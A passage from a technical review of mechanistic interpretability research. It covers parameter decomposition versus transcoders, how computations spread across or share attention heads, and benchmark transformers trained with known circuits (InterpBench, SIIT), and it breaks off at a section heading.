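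However, this comparison favored VPD because VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared.

The transcoders depended more than VPD on how they were trained. For example, a transcoder can learn from the original model's activations or from activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. An exact replacement for an MLP block would do about equally well either way. The transcoders tended to do well only under the conditions used in training, while VPD's results carried over better to other conditions. This is some evidence that VPD stays closer to the model's own computation, but not that it describes that computation with fewer units.

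Another test measured how coherent the units are by showing a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, then asking it to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. This held only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, which seems fair because those values made almost no difference to the loss.

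VPD had a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into narrower ones. Between a dictionary of about 4,000 features and one of about 32,000, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count is lower than 9,972 because they required a subcomponent to be active at least once per million tokens.)

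The masks help explain the difference. Suppose a mechanism copies any vector in a plane. Two subcomponents can do this, one for each axis, but an input along the diagonal needs both. A method could add a third subcomponent for the diagonal, so that this input needs only one. If only the needed subcomponents are on, the output is correct for all of these inputs. But if the input is (1, 0) and the diagonal subcomponent is also on, it adds (½, ½), and the output becomes (1½, ½). VPD penalizes this error because the diagonal subcomponent shouldn't affect the output when it isn't needed.

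The reason doesn't apply to the detector for eight perpendicular names, because its pieces are harmless on one another's inputs. The constant number of subcomponents suggests that either such cases are uncommon in this model or training doesn't find the splits.

### What happens between the two matrices

VPD splits an MLP block's two matrices into subcomponents but leaves the nonlinearity between them unchanged. Subcomponents of the first matrix add to the neurons' inputs, and subcomponents of the second act on the neurons' activations. Because of the nonlinearity, the subcomponents' effects on the output don't add up, even though the subcomponents sum to the original weights. For example, if one subcomponent adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −1, the neuron outputs 0, but it would output 1 with only the first.

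Two circuits that use different subcomponents of the input matrix could still interfere with each other through neurons they share, so having separate subcomponents doesn't show that the circuits are independent. A complete description of what circuits share would have to include these interactions as well as the subcomponents.

A preliminary analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that subcomponents in MLP blocks interact in simpler ways than they could in the worst case, although the training loss doesn't directly reward this. They suspect that this simplicity results indirectly from the masks. If many subcomponents affected one another on an input, it would be hard to remove most of them freely. This seems plausible, but they say the evidence is far from definitive.

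To trace circuits, they instead use attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent affects another. The graphs don't describe how that effect would change if the first subcomponent's activation were larger or a third subcomponent were absent, so one can't calculate the model's output from the graphs alone.

### What two similar prompts share

One of these graphs concerns the prompt "The princess lost her crown." The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find what was responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the set of subcomponents as far as possible while keeping that prediction. They did this once with random masks and a search for harmful removals, and once without either. They repeated the procedure for "his" in "The prince lost his crown."

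| | With the search | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents for "princess" | 150 | 6 |
| Subcomponents for "prince" | 160 | 6 |
| In both | 95 | 0 |
| Probability of "her", using importance values as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability of "her" under harmful removals | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The two small circuits share no subcomponents, but the two large ones share 95, a Jaccard overlap of 0.44. The apparent amount of sharing therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly one tests the supposedly unneeded parts, even when the units stay the same.

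Four of the six subcomponents for "princess" are in MLP blocks. Two in the first block respond to "princess", and the two outside the MLP blocks move that information to the next position through attention. Two in the third block respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun such as "her" more likely. When the model runs on the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents for "prince", it predicts "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is a default.

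This small circuit is easy to understand but incomplete. It gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does because it leaves out computations that make other words more likely. It fails when some of those computations are partly switched back on. One of its MLP subcomponents responds to scientific text as well as to women's names and related words, so the frequency penalty has not removed all polysemanticity.

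Interventions provide better evidence that some MLP subcomponents have a specific role. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing one subcomponent from the third MLP block lowers this to 0.243, removing one from the fourth lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favors other closing symbols, so it still seems to detect an open bracket but not which kind.

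In another experiment, the researchers changed the write direction of a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects. A conventional low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects for a given success rate. When trained on only ten examples, the adapter still had fewer side effects on nearby text but had more on text in general. The researchers acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used for little else.

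### Decomposing only what chosen inputs need

VPD takes a lot of compute even for a model this small. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that the network that predicts the importance values has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Training the decomposition took 13 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as training the model, and each step needed additional passes to search for harmful masks.

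Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by explaining the model's behavior only on a chosen set of inputs. On those inputs, a small number of subcomponents must reproduce the output with the remainder $\Delta$ turned off. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stays on and supplies the rest of the computation. Without the ordinary text, the subcomponents could have any effect on other inputs. When the researchers left it out, removing subcomponents caused severe side effects.

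They applied the method to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, using the same four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but did much worse on everything else (at least 2). Many of the subcomponents also serve other kinds of text, so deleting all 1,638 would not remove only the model's knowledge of CSS. Others are quite specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

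In a smaller experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey examined which subcomponents two closely related tasks share. The model correctly completes the conventional Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They decomposed the model for each prompt separately and for both together. The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents, of which 32 matched both separate decompositions, 18 matched only the one for numpy, and 19 matched only the one for pandas. The other 8 had no strong match.

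But these numbers depend on the choice of inputs. The same two prompts use at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. If two subcomponents always have the same activations on the chosen prompts, a single subcomponent can replace both by writing the sum of their outputs, so the targeted method can't distinguish them. Testing whether two circuits share a mechanism therefore requires inputs on which the mechanism's possible pieces vary separately.

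They then repeated the experiment on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token matrices. Removing the subcomponents specific to numpy or pandas erased the completion and left the model's behavior on other text almost unchanged. They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP block. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. Training had tested the decomposition on removals but not on swaps, so the swap is stronger evidence than the removals that the subcomponents are real mechanisms. The two completions are simple memorised associations, so success with them may not carry over to knowledge that a model uses in many ways.

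Different training runs don't always find the same subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that, for full decompositions of the four-layer model, the best matches between runs had an average cosine of 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism that needs a whole plane can be divided into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and only their sum is meaningful. But some could come from incomplete training or from subcomponents that reproduce the original model's output in a different way. Until researchers can tell these cases apart, finding that two circuits share a subcomponent in one run is weak evidence. Finding the same result in several runs would be more convincing.

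### Redundant mechanisms

Parameter decomposition can also miss a mechanism when another does the same job. Suppose either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer, and having both changes nothing. If a method marks the first as needed, it can remove any amount of the second without changing the output, so marking only one satisfies the third requirement and has a lower importance penalty than marking both. If two parts cancel each other, however, the method must keep both to satisfy that requirement.

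To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number and often switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so that each layer learned to do the task alone. Their method missed many of the subcomponents in those layers.

They then looked for signs of the same problem in the language models. If a subcomponent has a hidden backup, removing the subcomponent should do little damage to the full model but more to a model containing only the subcomponents marked as needed. They found some cases like this in the CSS decomposition and none in the one for numpy and pandas. The test applies to only a small share of subcomponents, so it can't show how common the problem is. Full decompositions have the same unsolved problem.

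Redundancy could also hide sharing between circuits. Suppose two tasks both use the same two redundant parts, and each task occurs on 1,000 positions. VPD could mark the first part as needed for both tasks, or the first part for one task and the second for the other. Both options mark the same number of parts at each position, but the second has a frequency penalty that is lower by 1 per position, because each part is marked as needed half as often. The decomposition would then show two separate circuits, although both tasks use the same two parts.

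## Attention heads: one computation over several heads, several computations in one head

One computation can spread over several attention heads, and a head can take part in several unrelated computations. This is true even though heads look like better units than MLP blocks, since a head does less and researchers can sometimes describe its role in one sentence.

Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each position so far into a key. The dot product of the query with each key is an attention score. A softmax turns these scores into nonnegative attention weights that sum to 1. The value and output matrices determine what the head reads from the positions it attends to and what it writes to the residual stream.

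### Induction heads and copying circuits

Induction heads are the standard example of attention heads with a clear role. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and the model reads A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found such heads across the layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. Some of them don't need an exact match. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently because of the shared vowel sound. It then copied the line break, as an induction head would after an exact match.

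Copying circuits also share core connections across tokens of different frequencies. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, prompts of the form "A B C D … A B C", which the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, added a control sample, and extracted three circuits per condition and model, 75 in total. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, but in the four larger models, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and connections specific to one band also helped on the others.

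Induction heads do this kind of copying, so they are natural candidates for the core. But these circuits consist of connections between components, and a list of heads leaves those connections out. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of a circuit's components instead of only the selected ones, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. They also didn't test for specialisation inside a component, so the heads in the core could have other roles too.

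A recognisable role doesn't have to belong to one head. According to *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), permuting the query and key weights among a model's induction heads barely worsens its prediction of the right token. Copying depends on a low-rank subspace that these heads share with the heads that feed them information. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models trained from different random initialisations and finds that the heads in the middle layers vary the most, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. We would expect this if training constrains what a layer's heads together add to the stream more than it constrains what each head contributes.

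### Known updates in perpendicular subspaces

This is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows what its heads should add. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids the problem by training transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, called factors. Each token contains evidence about every factor, and predicting the next token requires an up-to-date estimate of each factor's hidden state.

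*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers give each factor its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others. For two factors with three states each, a joint estimate needs eight numbers, one fewer than the nine combinations of states, while two separate estimates need only two numbers each. Transformers tended to learn the separate estimates even when the stream had plenty of dimensions for the joint one.

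The ICML study found that the heads need not divide up in the same way, with different heads for each factor. A head may specialise in one factor, several heads may combine to update one factor, or one head may contribute to several factors. The arrangement depends on how the influence of past tokens fades in each process, the number of heads, and training dynamics.

The reason is that the residual stream adds up the outputs of all the heads before a later layer reads them. At position $d$, an attention layer contributes

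$$\sum_h\sum_{s\le d}A^{(h)}_{d,s}\,W^{(h)}_{OV}\,x_s$$

where $A^{(h)}_{d,s}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $s$, and $W^{(h)}_{OV}$ combines its value and output matrices. Two sets of heads with the same sum produce the same predictions and therefore the same prediction loss. The task determines the sum but not the individual terms.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives what the sum should be for a single process with three states. If $x$ is the chance of switching to each of the other two states, a token $n$ positions back should contribute in proportion to $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda=1-3x$. For $x$ above ⅓, $\lambda$ is negative, so the contributions alternate in sign. One head can't produce this alternation because its attention weights are never negative. Transformers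 with one head predicted such sequences less well, while those with two heads learned the expected solution, in which the heads write in opposite directions. So a single computation can need two heads even when the model has nothing else to compute.

### Two factors and two heads

Now suppose a model has two heads and must track two factors. Factor A has $\lambda=0.5$ and factor B has $\lambda=-0.5$. Assigning one head to each factor fails, because factor B alone needs two heads. But two heads can still serve both factors exactly, in more than one way:

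| | 1 token back | 2 back | 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for factor A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Needed for factor B | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Solution 1: attention of head 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Solution 1: attention of head 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Solution 2: attention of head 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Solution 2: attention of head 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The heads put any remaining attention on the start of the text, where they read no information. The factors have separate subspaces, so a head's value and output weights can scale its contribution to each factor differently.

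In solution 1, head 1 writes to factor A with a scale of 1 and to factor B with a scale of −1, and head 2 writes to both with a scale of 1. Factor A receives the sum of the two heads' attention patterns, and factor B receives head 2's pattern minus head 1's, so neither head's pattern looks like the update to either factor.

Solution 2 is easier to misinterpret. Head 1 has the same scales as before, but head 2 now writes only to factor B, with a scale of 2. Two tokens back, factor B receives 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, as required. Head 1's attention pattern matches the update for factor A exactly, so a researcher would probably call it the head for factor A, but removing it would also disrupt the update for factor B.

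The ICML study introduces a quantity called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their value and output weights pass into a given subspace. For heads that only rescale each factor's update, as in this example, we can write it as

$$E_k(d,s)=\sum_h g_{h,k}\,A^{(h)}_{d,s}$$

where $g_{h,k}$ is head $h$'s scale for factor $k$. For factor A, this gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in both solutions. The individual heads differ, but their effective attention doesn't.

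Both updates are exactly right, so neither solution involves interference. Two circuits can therefore use perpendicular subspaces and still depend on the same heads. The drawback of effective subspace attention is that it requires knowing the relevant subspaces in advance, and finding them is much of the problem in a language model.

### Weight components that span heads

When Bushnaq and colleagues split their four-layer language model's weights by which parts it needs together, they treated each attention layer's heads as one set of matrices. A subcomponent of the query matrix reads one direction in the residual stream and can write to the queries of every head. The attention score in head $h$ is then a sum over pairs of query subcomponents $c$ and key subcomponents $c'$:

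$$\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_d)\,\big(u_c^{(h)}\cdot R_{d-s}\,u_{c'}^{(h)}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s)$$

The matrix $R_{d-s}$ encodes the distance between the two positions. Only the middle factor in each term depends on the head, so one pair of subcomponents can direct attention to nearby tokens in one head and to distant ones in another.

The layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely used 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. Most had some weight in every head, and none lay entirely in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads compute something together. Their caution is justified, because if several heads read the same direction on the same inputs, the method's penalties favor one subcomponent that spans the heads over a separate one for each. Having some weight in a head also doesn't show that the head uses the subcomponent for anything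 important.

The evidence is better for attention to the previous token. Several heads in the layer attend to it, including one that gives it about 60% of its attention and that researchers would usually call the previous-token head. The query and key subcomponents with the largest weights interact most strongly at short distances in several heads, and they are necessary at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. Removing this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. On individual prompts, removing only the interaction between the two subcomponents also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

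The heads could be moving the same information several times, or each could move something different. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' value and output weights read from and write to. The overlap was close to that of random matrices, slightly lower for reading and slightly higher for writing. This isn't zero, although they describe the subspaces as non-overlapping. They conclude that the heads probably carry mostly different information, but that the evidence is weak. If so, the heads attend by the same rule but copy mostly different information.

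The same query subcomponent also takes part in a second behavior, in which it interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". The network needs this key subcomponent on 16% of tokens. Together, the two subcomponents direct attention to earlier syntax boundaries, which could help the model close a bracket or continue a list. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, two others attend to boundaries only a few tokens back, and another attends weakly and only to very recent boundaries. The previous-token head also takes part, so this layer has one computation spread over several heads and at least two computations in one head.

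Some computations are spread over fewer heads. Another query subcomponent has nearly all of its weight in two heads. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. This rule is imprecise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

### Sharing heads without running out of them

Researchers often use "attention superposition" to mean that a computation is spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. Their results don't establish that this happens. Toy models show why the distinction matters.

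Researchers at Anthropic trained a small model on rules that combine an earlier token with the current one, for example "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 5, predict 8". If a head attends only to the 0, its value and output weights receive no information about the current token, so they can't produce a different answer for each one. In a model with two heads, one attended to the current token and wrote the answer that would be right if a 0 had occurred. The other cancelled that answer if there was no 0. The researchers concluded that this was closer to building a complex feature from simple ones than to superposition.

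In another toy model, two tokens with values from 1 to 4 jointly determine the answer. Each of the two heads learned an order of preference. The first attends to a 2 if there is one, and otherwise to a 3, a 4 or a 1, in that order. The second has the reverse order. If the tokens are 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3, which implies that there is no 2, so it supports the answer for every pair that contains a 3 but no 2. The second head attends to the 4 and supports the answer for every pair that contains a 4 but no 1. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads.

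A critic pointed out that one head with at least four dimensions could solve the whole task by averaging information from the two tokens. The trained model used both heads even when they had that many dimensions, so a shortage of units wasn't necessary for sharing. The same was true of the pairwise-AND network that had enough neurons for every pair. Two heads with one dimension each also solved the task, so the same scheme works when dimensions are scarce.

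### Features that combine heads

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for computations spread over several heads in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a multitoken transcoder, which detects features at earlier positions and moves each feature to the current position using a weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns specific to that feature. This combination has the same form as effective subspace attention, but the transcoder learns the features and weights instead of starting from known subspaces.

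For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They also found features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single attention pattern can do.

The combined version was bound to have some advantage, because a feature that can use any combination of heads can also use just one. The size of the advantage and the clearer features are more informative. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence and present all their results as preliminary. The evidence also doesn't count against every head as a unit, because the induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and many of them used nearly the same combination of heads.

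Even a whole attention layer may be too narrow a unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the information that the heads in layers 4 and 10 move. It needed roughly half as many active features as separate SAEs for the two layers to reach the same error, which suggests that some features involve heads in both layers.

### Three behaviors in one head, or one behavior described badly

Luger and colleagues found a clear case of unrelated behaviors in one head. Earlier research had identified an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as "776" and "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviors. Describing a behavior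 in words can still miss details. For example, the head attends strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones, which Luger and colleagues discovered only by trying every year.

Clusters do not prove that the head runs separate computations. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by splitting the head into several heads with one behavior each and checking that together they reproduce the original. *Beyond Components* splits heads and MLP blocks along orthogonal singular directions of their weights and reports several independent computations within a single component, including on the IOI task.

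Another head probably has only one behavior, though it at first seemed to have several. It selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text, where it also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue. In every case Luger and colleagues examined, it attends to and copies content that the model has marked as relevant. The features that mark relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. In the line-width head's years behavior, by contrast, the features mapped close together are all about years. Luger and colleagues have looked at only a few examples and are not fully convinced that the answer-selection head has a single role.

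Researchers can mistake an attention head's single role for several if they describe it too narrowly, or mistake several roles for one if they study only one task.

### A changing role with fixed weights

The same issue affects the most recent evidence that a head's role changes with the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters whether a small graph has arrows from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. They kept these facts the same but changed the instruction, asking either whether the path from A through B to C exists or whether the direct arrow from A to C exists.

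Changing the instruction changed how strongly the same heads influenced later parts of the model. In the smallest model, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Influence here means the later head's response to a fixed disturbance of the earlier head, each measured relative to that head's normal variation.

In two of the models, Mohapatra and Bassett then edited the activations in an early layer without changing the prompt. The edit made the model answer about a different fact from the one in its written instruction, and the same later heads began responding to the new fact. Mohapatra and Bassett also predicted how one head would respond to a change in another. In Gemma-2-9B, predictions based on the model's current state had 53.6% less squared error than predictions that averaged over both states, but in Qwen3-14B they had only 5.0% less.

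This is good evidence that the effects of a head depend on context, but weaker evidence that the head itself does several things. A head that always carries the fact needed to follow the instruction would respond to different facts after the edit, but its role would be the same. The measured influence also includes effects that pass through the components in between. If an MLP block between two heads responds differently under the second instruction, the influence changes even if both heads do what they did before. Showing that a head has two roles requires ruling out a single description that covers both.

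### When a head is a sound unit

A head is a good unit if one description fits what it does on a broad range of text, and if other heads don't supply or cancel much of its contribution to the computation being studied. Establishing the first condition requires studying the head on more than one task, and its attention pattern isn't enough to establish the second. Induction heads come closest to meeting both. When several heads perform a computation together, the group is the better unit, and the quantity to explain is the sum of the heads' contributions to the relevant subspace.

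Heads are also better candidates for units than MLP blocks. A head uses the same attention weights for everything it moves from earlier positions to a given position. If two computations need different weights at the same position, one head can't do both alone. An MLP block has no such restriction, because each of its neurons has its own nonlinearity and can be active while the others are off. In this respect, a head is more like a neuron, and a whole attention layer is like an MLP block. Circuits made of whole components therefore divide attention more finely than they divide the MLPs.

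Researchers can at least start dividing an MLP block by looking at its neurons, but an attention head's internal dimensions have no such natural axes, because multiplying its value matrix by any invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse leaves its behavior unchanged. Two circuits could use the same attention pattern to move information in perpendicular directions, and nothing in the architecture would show where one ends and the other begins. Researchers would have to use subspaces or weight components to separate them.

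## Test models with several known circuits trained through one MLP

A method that splits a layer into subspaces or weight components always returns some split, and in an ordinary language model nobody knows the right one. To test such a method, researchers need a network whose circuits they already know.

Published circuits are a poor substitute for known ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched each component of GPT-2 Small on the IOI task and counted how often the answer changed. Patching a component in Wang and colleagues' published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for other components, but some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. Patching the first MLP block changed the answer 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues hadn't studied that block, so an earlier evaluation that used their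 circuit as the right answer would have penalized a method for correctly including it.

SAEs have the same problem, because researchers don't know a model's true features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compares SAEs with dictionaries trained under supervision for a particular task. These dictionaries are a useful reference, but only for features that someone thought to label.

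Another option is to compile the network from a program. *Tracr* turns short, readable programs into transformer weights, so the circuit is known by construction. But most of the resulting weights are zero, and the features don't share dimensions unless someone compresses the model afterwards. A method could do well on these networks and still fail on trained ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore train networks by gradient descent, with a loss that forces them to use a chosen circuit.

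### Training a circuit into a transformer

Their method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researchers write a small program, called the high-level model, and assign each of its variables to a component of the transformer. During training, they patch the program and the transformer in the same way and penalize any difference in the results.

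Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing $s=a+b$ and then $s+c$, and one attention head is meant to hold $s$. On the input 2 + 3 + 4, replacing $s$ with its value from 5 + 1 + 7 makes the program output 6 + 4 = 10. The transformer should also output 10 when the head's activation on the first input is replaced with its activation on the second.

IIT never disturbs the components that have no role in the program, so they can still affect the output. For example, a network that should compute $3x+2$ could have one component that supplies $3x+2$ and two unused ones that supply $x$ and $-x$. The unused components cancel, so every output is right and patching the first component works as intended. But at $x=1$, replacing only the $x$ component's value with its value from $x=5$ changes the output from 5 to 9.

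Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty for this. Let $M$ be the transformer, $H$ the program, $V$ a variable with its assigned component, and $U$ an unused component. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $y_1$ is the right answer to $x_1$, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}L={}&w_1\,\ell\big(M(x_1),\,y_1\big)\\&+w_2\,\ell\big(M(x_1;V\leftarrow x_2),\,H(x_1;V\leftarrow x_2)\big)\\&+w_3\,\ell\big(M(x_1;U\leftarrow x_2),\,y_1\big)\end{aligned}$$

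The arrow means that the value comes from the run on $x_2$, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first term trains the transformer to do the task, the second trains the assigned components to behave like the program's variables, and the third trains the unused components not to affect the output.

Each term has a matching accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the share of correct answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the patched transformer agrees with the patched program. Strict interchange intervention accuracy is how often the output stays the same after patching an unused component.

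### How reliable the known circuits are

InterpBench has 86 small transformers trained this way. Of these, 85 perform tasks from Tracr programs, such as counting tokens or reversing words, and one performs a simplified version of IOI. Gupta and colleagues evaluated the IOI model and 16 of the program-based models in detail. On one task, the InterpBench model's weight distribution was much more like that of an ordinarily trained transformer than the Tracr-compiled model's was (KL divergence of 0.16 versus 6.87).

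In all 16 models, patching any single unused component changed at most 9% of the answers, and usually none. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unused components with their averages at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% across the 14 classification tasks. They point out that changing so many activations together can push any network into states it never normally reaches, but the drops in accuracy may also mean that unused components matter in combination.

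Setting a single unused component to zero could also change the output. In a model that computes the difference between the fractions of open and closed brackets, zeroing the median unused component changed the answer 75% of the time. This can happen because the strictness term allows an unused component to add a constant vector. Li and Subramani checked for this possibility by replacing activations with their averages.

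The models are still useful for comparing methods. ACDC, which tests and removes connections by intervention, found the known circuits better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. An earlier comparison on manually discovered circuits had shown no clear difference. EAP-IG, one of the methods Li and Subramani used, did about as well as ACDC, while the version without integrated gradients did worst.

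However, the gradients in these models are very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained the models until all intervention accuracies reached 100%. The benchmark may therefore make gradient-based methods look worse than they would on an ordinary network. Each model also performs only one task, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether a method separates two circuits in the same block.

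### Several tasks through the same block

In 2024, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso extended SIIT to several tasks and changed the training procedure. In their combined models, the circuits for different tasks pass through the same MLP block but use different attention heads.

The original procedure updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss term. A single update on the summed loss had worked worse. Anders and Garriga-Alonso traced this to the optimizer, Adam, which scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients. With the default decay rate of 0.999, this average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Lowering the rate to 0.9 shortened it to about ten steps, and training on the summed loss then worked.

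They also changed how the strictness term chooses components. Patching one unused component at a time detects two components that cancel each other out, but can miss two that back each other up. If two unused heads hold the same information, the network can use one while the other is patched. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore choose each unused component independently with probability ½ and patch all the chosen ones together, so two unused heads are both patched a quarter of the time. They present backup as a plausible risk, not something they observed.

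The remaining, smaller changes were to lower the learning rate gradually and to set the weights of the three terms to 0.4, 1 and 0.4. The first and third terms both reward giving the right answer, and together they now have less weight than the second, which enforces the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues later used the single update, the joint patching and the falling learning rate to train 69 more InterpBench models, most of which reached at least 99.9% on all three accuracies. These models also perform only one task each. Their proposed future work includes models with many circuits and training on subspaces instead of whole heads.

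### The four tasks and how they combine

Anders and Garriga-Alonso wrote programs for four tasks and first trained each one into its own transformer, to check that a transformer could learn the intended circuit.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Are the brackets balanced? | "(())" yes, "())(" no |
| Are there more open than closed brackets? | "(()" yes, "())" no |
| Blank out a letter that repeats the one before it | a a b c c a → a _ b c _ a |
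| Blank out a letter that occurred anywhere earlier | a a b c c a b c → a _ b c _ _ _ _ |

The program for balanced brackets keeps a running count, adding 1 for "(" and subtracting 1 for ")". A string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string "())(" gives the counts 1, 0, −1, 0, so it fails only the first condition. The string "(()" gives 1, 2, 1, so it fails only the second.

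Random strings almost always fail at least one test, so a network could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering no. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore included many strings that pass exactly one test. These strings also make the interventions more informative. If a string fails only the second test, replacing that result with a pass should change the answer to yes, whereas replacing one result would not change the answer for a string that fails both.

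To combine tasks, a token at the start of each sequence identifies the task, and an otherwise unused head is assigned to read it. Each task keeps its own program, and the combined program returns the answer for the task that the token identifies. Variables from different tasks are assigned to the same components only in the MLP blocks.

Some interventions patch the task-reading head between sequences from different tasks, because otherwise the head would never learn its role. This causes a problem when the tasks have different vocabularies. If a patch turns a sequence of letters into a bracket task, "a" and "b" can stand for the two brackets because they have the same token numbers, but "c" has no counterpart. The program then replaces "c" with a random bracket. The transformer can't predict which bracket the program drew, so its training target is partly random on these interventions.

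Anders released the single-task and combined models in August 2024 in the collection *polysemantic-benchmarks* (evanhanders, 2024). The combined models show how to specify a shared block in advance, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not test whether any neurons in those blocks had become polysemantic. They had planned to train SAEs on the models but ran out of time.

### What the shared block leaves open

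The known answer for these models includes which circuits share an MLP block, but not which neurons, subspaces or weights they share inside it.

The interventions replace the block's activation as a whole, so the loss does not depend on how the block computes it. A network that used half its neurons for a bracket task and the other half for a letter task would have the same loss as one that used every neuron for both, provided their blocks had the same outputs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso could have assigned the tasks to chosen subspaces that overlap on the same neurons, but they decided against this because they wanted polysemanticity to arise from training.

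Training doesn't require the circuits to share neurons or to use separate ones, so it is hard to predict which arrangement it produced. Only one task determines the answer on each sequence, so circuits can share neurons with little risk of interfering. But the combined models perform only a few simple tasks, so an MLP block may have enough neurons to keep the circuits separate.

Two tasks could share neurons for reasons other than packing. Both bracket tasks depend on the number of open brackets minus the number of closed ones, and a neuron that computes this difference for both would be a common mechanism. Combining the datasets also creates some overlap. Because "(" and "a" have the same token number, they enter the network as the same vector. If the two tasks use the same input direction, this numbering could be the reason.

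These uncertainties affect any later test. Anders and Garriga-Alonso note that if an SAE failed to find the expected features in one of their models, the cause could be either the SAE or the training of the circuits. One could reduce this ambiguity by first inspecting the neurons on each task, or by training a model whose target also includes the arrangement inside the block.

### Finding overlapping circuits from gradients

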